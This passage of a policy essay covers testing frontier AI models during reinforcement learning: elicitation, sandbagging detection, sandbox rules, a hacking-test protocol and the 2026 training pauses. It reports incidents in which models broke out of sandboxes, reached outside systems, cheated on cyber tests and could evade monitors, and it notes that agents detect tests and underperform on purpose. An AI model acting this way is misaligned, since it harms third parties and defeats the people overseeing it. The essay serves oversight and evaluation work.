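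The 37-point difference shows at most that a score reflects the model and harness together. It isn't progress over time or evidence that Astra had trained on the test. Astra might have trained with similar features and come to depend on them, or the features might help any model on long tasks. An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving the same features to models that had never trained with them.

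The standard harness gives a fairer score for comparing models, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), likewise runs every model in a uniform set-up. For a dangerous-capability test, the higher score is more relevant, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best. An evaluator who has to do both should report both scores.

### Testing a model after training it

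*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that tests establish only a lower bound on a model's ability. (This Barnett is not the co-founder of Mechanize.) A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean that the evaluator hasn't found the right way to ask. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

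AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. Evaluators can try better software and higher limits without changing the model's weights. If the score is still low, they can fine-tune a copy of the model and test that.

The classic experiment on this method, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), used models whose hidden abilities were known. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover it fully, and training on one task could also recover hidden abilities on others. RL also often worked, though less reliably.

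AISI ran an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared a set of models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full scores, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

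This ambiguity matters little for estimating misuse if an attacker could do the same training, but it matters much more to a developer that wants to know whether its model is deceiving it.

AISI warns that an agent that recognizes a test might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. This is a practical concern because agents can often identify the environment they are running in. When AISI ran an agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes, the agent identified the institute by name despite AISI's countermeasures.

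RL elicitation doesn't work on a model that deliberately fails every attempt, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce, just as with a model that can't do the task. An evaluator can address this by training the model on a few demonstrations first, then switching to RL once some attempts succeed. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can write demonstrations of methods that people haven't discovered. This is a strong objection to training on examples, but a weaker one to RL with a hidden flag, because the grader will reward an unfamiliar method if the model ever tries one that works.

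The evaluator also has to decide how much to train the model. A sensible amount is what a plausible attacker could match, as in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the risk. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous data out of pretraining. The filtering worked, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

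With this method, the evaluator creates a more dangerous model than the one it received. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a safety argument relies on the evaluator having better access than attackers, preventing theft of the weights becomes critical. Sharing the weights with outside evaluators adds another place from which they could leak. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that relates types of access to their security risks. To limit the risk of a leak, the outside evaluator could choose the training tasks and settings while the developer runs the training on its own secured computers, so the tuned weights never leave. The evaluator would then need records of the run to confirm that the developer trained the copy properly.

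### Rules for keeping the test inside the sandbox

After its models broke into other organizations' systems, Anthropic asked every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- **Isolation.** By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can reach only the model's interface. Partners verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
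- **Solvable tasks.** Partners confirm that each task can be solved in principle, because agents facing an impossible one often look for a way around it.
- **Explicit scope.** The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person if the model leaves the scope and ends the exercise.

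Under the rule on scope, partners should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is false if someone has misconfigured the sandbox, and a model that reaches a working website may then conclude that the website is part of the simulation. The instruction not to access the internet applies whether or not the connection is open.

Checking that tasks are solvable is hard because a reference solution can pass tests that reject other correct solutions. The original fix passed the tests for every SWE-bench task, but OpenAI's audit still found faulty tasks. A better check is to have a person solve each task from the instructions alone. This is expensive, but skipping it can cause problems like those in the Hugging Face incident, where 198 unsolved tasks led to most of the message-board discussions.

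AISI had its own incident, in which agents it had given internet access for a hacking test acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised that, before restarting them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider the design of its tests and environments. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most testing.

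Evaluators disagree about whether hacking tests should ever have internet access. Irregular, a company that runs such tests, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled access is sometimes critical, because attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate them. For training, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that developers should currently give frontier models no live internet access. These positions are compatible, since a test is much shorter than a training run and people can watch it more closely. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests if it and the partner can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. An offline copy of the documentation and software an attacker would use could make many of these exceptions unnecessary, though it wouldn't help test whether the model can research a live target.

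Monitoring also makes the scores more accurate. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who reads the transcripts can report how many successes came from the intended skill and how many from a shortcut. Both figures are useful, because exploiting a flaw in the sandbox may itself show hacking skill.

### Who may train on the saved rollouts

Anthropic's rules for partners and AISI's three changes cover what happens while a test is running, but not what happens to the saved rollouts afterwards. METR asks developers not to train on its public tasks, but a developer could follow that request literally and still train on transcripts of its model solving them.

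A workable rule would prohibit training on rollouts from dangerous-capability tests by default. It would cover RL, supervised fine-tuning and mid-training, for later models as well as the one tested. The developer would store the rollouts separately, put a canary string in each file, and record who had opened them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the assessment and development teams for objectivity, and this would also make the rule easier to enforce.

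Some exceptions would be reasonable, such as training a monitor to recognize escape attempts, because real transcripts of such attempts are scarce. A developer that does this should record which models it trained on which rollouts. The same test can no longer serve as a held-out test for those models or for any model trained on their outputs. The rule would also have to apply to outside evaluators, since they keep their own transcripts and may work for several developers.

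### A protocol for one hacking test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can exploit flaws in web applications, and how much a modest amount of practice would improve its performance. The evaluator collects 300 capture-the-flag exercises from one archive and commissions another 100 from people who haven't seen the archive. People solve every exercise without seeing its solution, and the evaluator removes any published solutions from the containers.

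The evaluator divides the archive into 180 exercises for training, 20 for deciding when to stop and 100 for the final test. The evaluator keeps close variants of an exercise in the same part, so the final test contains no near copies of the training exercises. The 100 commissioned exercises are the held-out test. Before any training, the evaluator writes down the training budget, the computing allowance per attempt and the two harnesses it will use.

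The evaluator then checks the isolation and tests three copies of the model, all with safeguards reduced. The first has had no extra training, the second has trained on bug-fixing tasks, and the third has trained for the same number of steps on the 180 hacking exercises. Without the second copy, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the third had learned about hacking or just become better at working at a command line. Each copy gets eight attempts per exercise. The table shows the share of exercises each copy solved at least once, using invented results for one harness.

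| Copy of the model | Same archive | Held-out exercises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 40% | 25% |
| Trained on bug fixing | 46% | 32% |
| Trained on hacking exercises | 72% | 38% |

Hacking practice raised the score by 32 points on the same archive but only 13 points on the held-out exercises, so most of the gain was specific to that source. Bug-fixing practice accounts for 7 of the 13 points, and the remaining 6 may be due to chance. Suppose the hacking-trained copy solved 14 held-out exercises that the bug-fixing copy missed, and missed 8 that it solved. The 6-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.7, which is compatible with no effect. The 26-point difference on the archive is too large to explain by chance. Training the same model twice can also give different results, so the evaluator should repeat both training runs if the budget allows.

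The difference between the untrained copy's scores of 40% and 25% needs a separate check, because the archive may be easier or the model may have seen parts of it before. The evaluator can investigate this by testing an older model that predates both sets. The evaluator should also report single-attempt scores, because an attacker on a live network may get only one try.

If the hacking-trained copy had improved on neither test, the evaluator would first look at its scores on the 180 training exercises. If those had risen, the model learned the exercises but the skill didn't carry over to the tests. If they had stayed flat, the training failed, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from the tests about what the model could do after better training.

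The published result would include all six scores, the training budget, the harnesses and the number of successes that relied on shortcuts. It would describe the 38% as what this amount of training achieved, since a larger budget or better method might achieve more. The evaluator would then delete the hacking-trained weights, or keep them under the developer's strictest security if someone needs to repeat the test. The no-training rule would apply to the rollouts from all three copies. The successful rollouts from the hacking-trained copy need the most protection, because another developer could use them to teach its own model the same skill.

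## What follows for decisions to train, pause or release a model

Testing a model only before release would be too late if RL takes it past a capability threshold during training. A model only predicts text in pretraining, but in RL it runs commands and uses tools on the company's own computers. A model that becomes dangerous during RL is therefore already acting before anyone considers releasing it.

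Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises by 4 points a week during a 12-week run, from 20 to 68, and the company's threshold is 50. The model crosses the threshold after seven and a half weeks. A company that tests only at the end will have run it for another four and a half weeks with safeguards meant for a weaker model. If the score rises by g points a week, tests are T weeks apart and results take d weeks, the company needs an alarm at

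alarm level = threshold − g × (T + d)

If the company tests every two weeks and gets each result a week later, the alarm level is 50 − 4 × 3 = 38. A model that scores just under 38 on one test and gains 4 points a week could reach nearly 46 by the next test and nearly 50 by the time the company sees that second result.

Progress may not be steady. A model rarely completes a long attack until it is reliable at every step, so a test of the whole attack might show almost no improvement until late in training. Evaluators should test each step separately as well as the whole attack.

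A test triggered only by a planned release would miss any model the company doesn't intend to release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was not intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests indicated the safeguards on the company's released products would have prevented the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the version inside the company can be more dangerous than the one customers eventually get.

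Pre-release tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that its models showed more severe misalignment in incidents than its pre-release audits indicated.

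### What triggers a test

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned to evaluate models during training, as well as before and after deployment. In 2023 and 2024, companies tied these evaluations mainly to effective compute, the amount of training computation adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI planned a test at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic planned one after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning, and Google DeepMind planned one after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

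Compute triggers suit pretraining better than RL. Post-training that adds 5% to a model's training compute falls far short of a doubling, but Epoch AI estimates that it can improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. A gain that large would set off all three triggers, but a developer would have to test the model to detect it. Time-based triggers avoid this problem, though a model can change a lot in three months.

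Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model becomes dangerous between tests, which is the idea behind the formula above. If a model reaches a threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 as Version 3, which relaxes some older requirements and relies more on published risk reports, a roadmap and outside review.

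The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at trigger points during development. Companies choose the trigger points, for example by training compute or stage of development. A company could therefore comply with the code using a test schedule that suits pretraining and still miss a jump in capability during RL.

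OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber ability as Critical, its top level, if the model can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also qualifies if, told only the broad aim, it can plan a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

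OpenAI's legal commitments are narrower. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's frontier AI law and the EU code. Its risk process covers models that OpenAI offers to outsiders and, "in some cases", models used internally, "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model that is very good at hacking but used only inside the company might not be covered unless it could also evade oversight. OpenAI describes some of its internal practices as going beyond current legal requirements, so it could presumably relax them without breaking the law.

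Another approach is to require a safety case before training starts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. By October 2026, OpenAI was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation could go ahead, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). These cases include results from tests in which teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment.

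A safety case for an RL run has to cover the model the run will produce, which nobody has tested yet. Developers could therefore approve the run only up to a stated level of ability. If the model reached that level, they would stop training until they had made a new safety case.

### Triggers that companies proposed in November

At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggested basing the levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

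perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is a poor basis for a threshold in RL training. Pretraining directly optimizes for lower perplexity, but RL could make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between labs. A threshold for RL would therefore have to rest on the other evaluations.

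The same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic wants Congress to require all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days.

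A delay between the end of a model's training and its use in building its successor would give evaluators time to test the model. It wouldn't help with what the model does during its own training.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the other jobs one by one. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer.

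The second reason for caution was Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra was Critical. Acting on a suspicion made sense because the model would otherwise have kept running while evaluators gathered proof.

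OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements, while continuing to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that, according to Anthropic, the company's guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks. It had also paused outside cyber evaluations and, briefly, its own. By then most RL had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier to flag escape attempts.

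Anthropic designed the RL version of this classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it. If training simply gave flagged rollouts lower scores, it would favour both good behaviour and misbehaviour the classifier missed.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI says the summer's security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much compute as running it. The overhead for a whole training run would be smaller, because updating the weights also takes compute. If 70% of a run's compute went to generating rollouts, monitoring them all would add about 14% to the run's total.

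Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to stop the job if they don't. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after its first suspicious act, which is a long time for a fast hacking agent.

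OpenAI later shortened the last part of this process. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that must approve a research job before a model can generate output for it. Once a person or a monitoring model decides to stop a job, output ends within 35 seconds. If the service itself fails, frontier research models stop generating until it works again. Every job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.

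Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was staff time. In a security drive that began in April, before the summer's incidents, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused development of most new features. Some researchers also left pretraining or reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards.

Neither company has published how much more capable its models would have been without the pauses. The companies gave up time and computing, but those losses can't be used to estimate how much capability two weeks of RL adds.

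### OpenAI's second pause and the offline web

OpenAI paused frontier training again after a research model got out of its restricted environment and reached an outside chatbot. It got out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both give 20 September. The earlier date is probably a typo.

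OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, without live internet access. The models train in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages they can search and browse. They still have browsers and coding tools, and can communicate only with approved agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but does not explain which safeguards would qualify.

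The model that escaped in September was already in an offline environment, so the protection from removing internet access depends on the barriers that enforce it. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its most capable hacking models attack those barriers. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models found flaws giving limited internet access in almost every service that had kept outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. OpenAI says the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is weaker than finding no route at all, because it depends on the monitors working.

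The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

A stricter option is an air gap, physically disconnecting the data centres from the internet. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world. He doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

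Training on saved pages could also leave gaps in a model's skills where those pages don't reproduce something that live websites do. OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluations, but it hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

Anthropic announced a different kind of delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can see neither the original date nor the new one. It still believes that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had described a delay of more than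 a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Delaying pretraining gives a company time to prepare before the new model exists, but it does little about the risk from RL on models the company already has.

### Whether restrictions also slow safety training

Restricting environments can also delay safety work, because safety researchers use the same infrastructure. OpenAI uses the same kind of sandbox for training and evaluation. Developers train models to respect limits partly through RL, and they need working sandboxes to check whether that training succeeded. A ban on all RL would stop the runs that teach a model to stay within its permissions, along with the runs that make it better at hacking.

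OpenAI's experience suggests that a selective pause avoids much of this. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the secured environments first, and continued smaller training runs to study models' behaviour while the largest was paused. Some of the paused environments may have been harming safety anyway. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic identified their RL environments as a source of the summer's problems, so repairing them was safety work.

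The objection is stronger when the safety work requires the most capable model. Small models may never show the failures that worry researchers. OpenAI, for example, found problems during long-running use that its tests had missed. Researchers then have to run the risky model to make it safer. The reasonable course is to build a secure environment for that work before doing more capability training.

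Exempting anything labelled "safety" would be a mistake. A run that trains a model to find software flaws for defenders also teaches it to find them for attackers. Tech Trenches makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's 14-day rule, which exempts alignment, security and safety research but lets the company decide what counts. A better rule would depend on what the model can access and what skill the reward reinforces, whatever the run's purpose.

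### Astra's restricted release

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, based on several kinds of test, and began releasing it two days later. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

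OpenAI released the model widely but limited access to its strongest cyber functions. A small group of testers got those first, and access for defensive work was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general version uses refusal training, classifiers for detecting misuse, and monitors that can stop the model if it exceeds its permissions.

When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because similar attempts tend to fail together, and the classifiers might catch an attempt that the model doesn't refuse. But refusals alone would be weak protection against a persistent attacker.

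OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic's models behaved very differently from one kind of task to another, so Astra may behave worse on other tasks.

The restrictions also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards may slow or stop permitted work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI can adjust the safeguards after release because it controls the computers that run the model.

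### What users can add after release

A developer deciding whether to release a model should consider what users could turn it into. If the model stays on the developer's computers, users can give it better tools and many attempts at a task. They can also train another model on its successful rollouts. If the developer releases the weights, users can also train the model itself, for example to remove its refusals.

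Suppose a model scores 40 on a hacking test, and the developer won't release anything that could exceed 60. The developer finds that better tools add 10 points and that practice on hacking exercises adds another 13. (These figures are invented.)

| Type of release | Score to compare with the limit of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Hosted by the developer, no user training | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Open weights | 40 + 10 + 13 = 63 |

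The same model qualifies for a hosted release but not for an open one. The gains from training and from better tools may not simply add together, so the developer should test a trained copy with the better tools instead of adding separate results.

The open-weight score also needs a larger safety margin because a release is permanent. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* reports that Altman gave this as a reason for more testing when OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model or withdraw it, but it can't recall downloaded weights, and people who have them can keep training the model as better methods and new environments appear. Cheap public collections such as *SWE-smith* show how quickly the supply of training tasks can grow, so a developer releasing weights should assume that future users can train the model more effectively than the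 developer can today.
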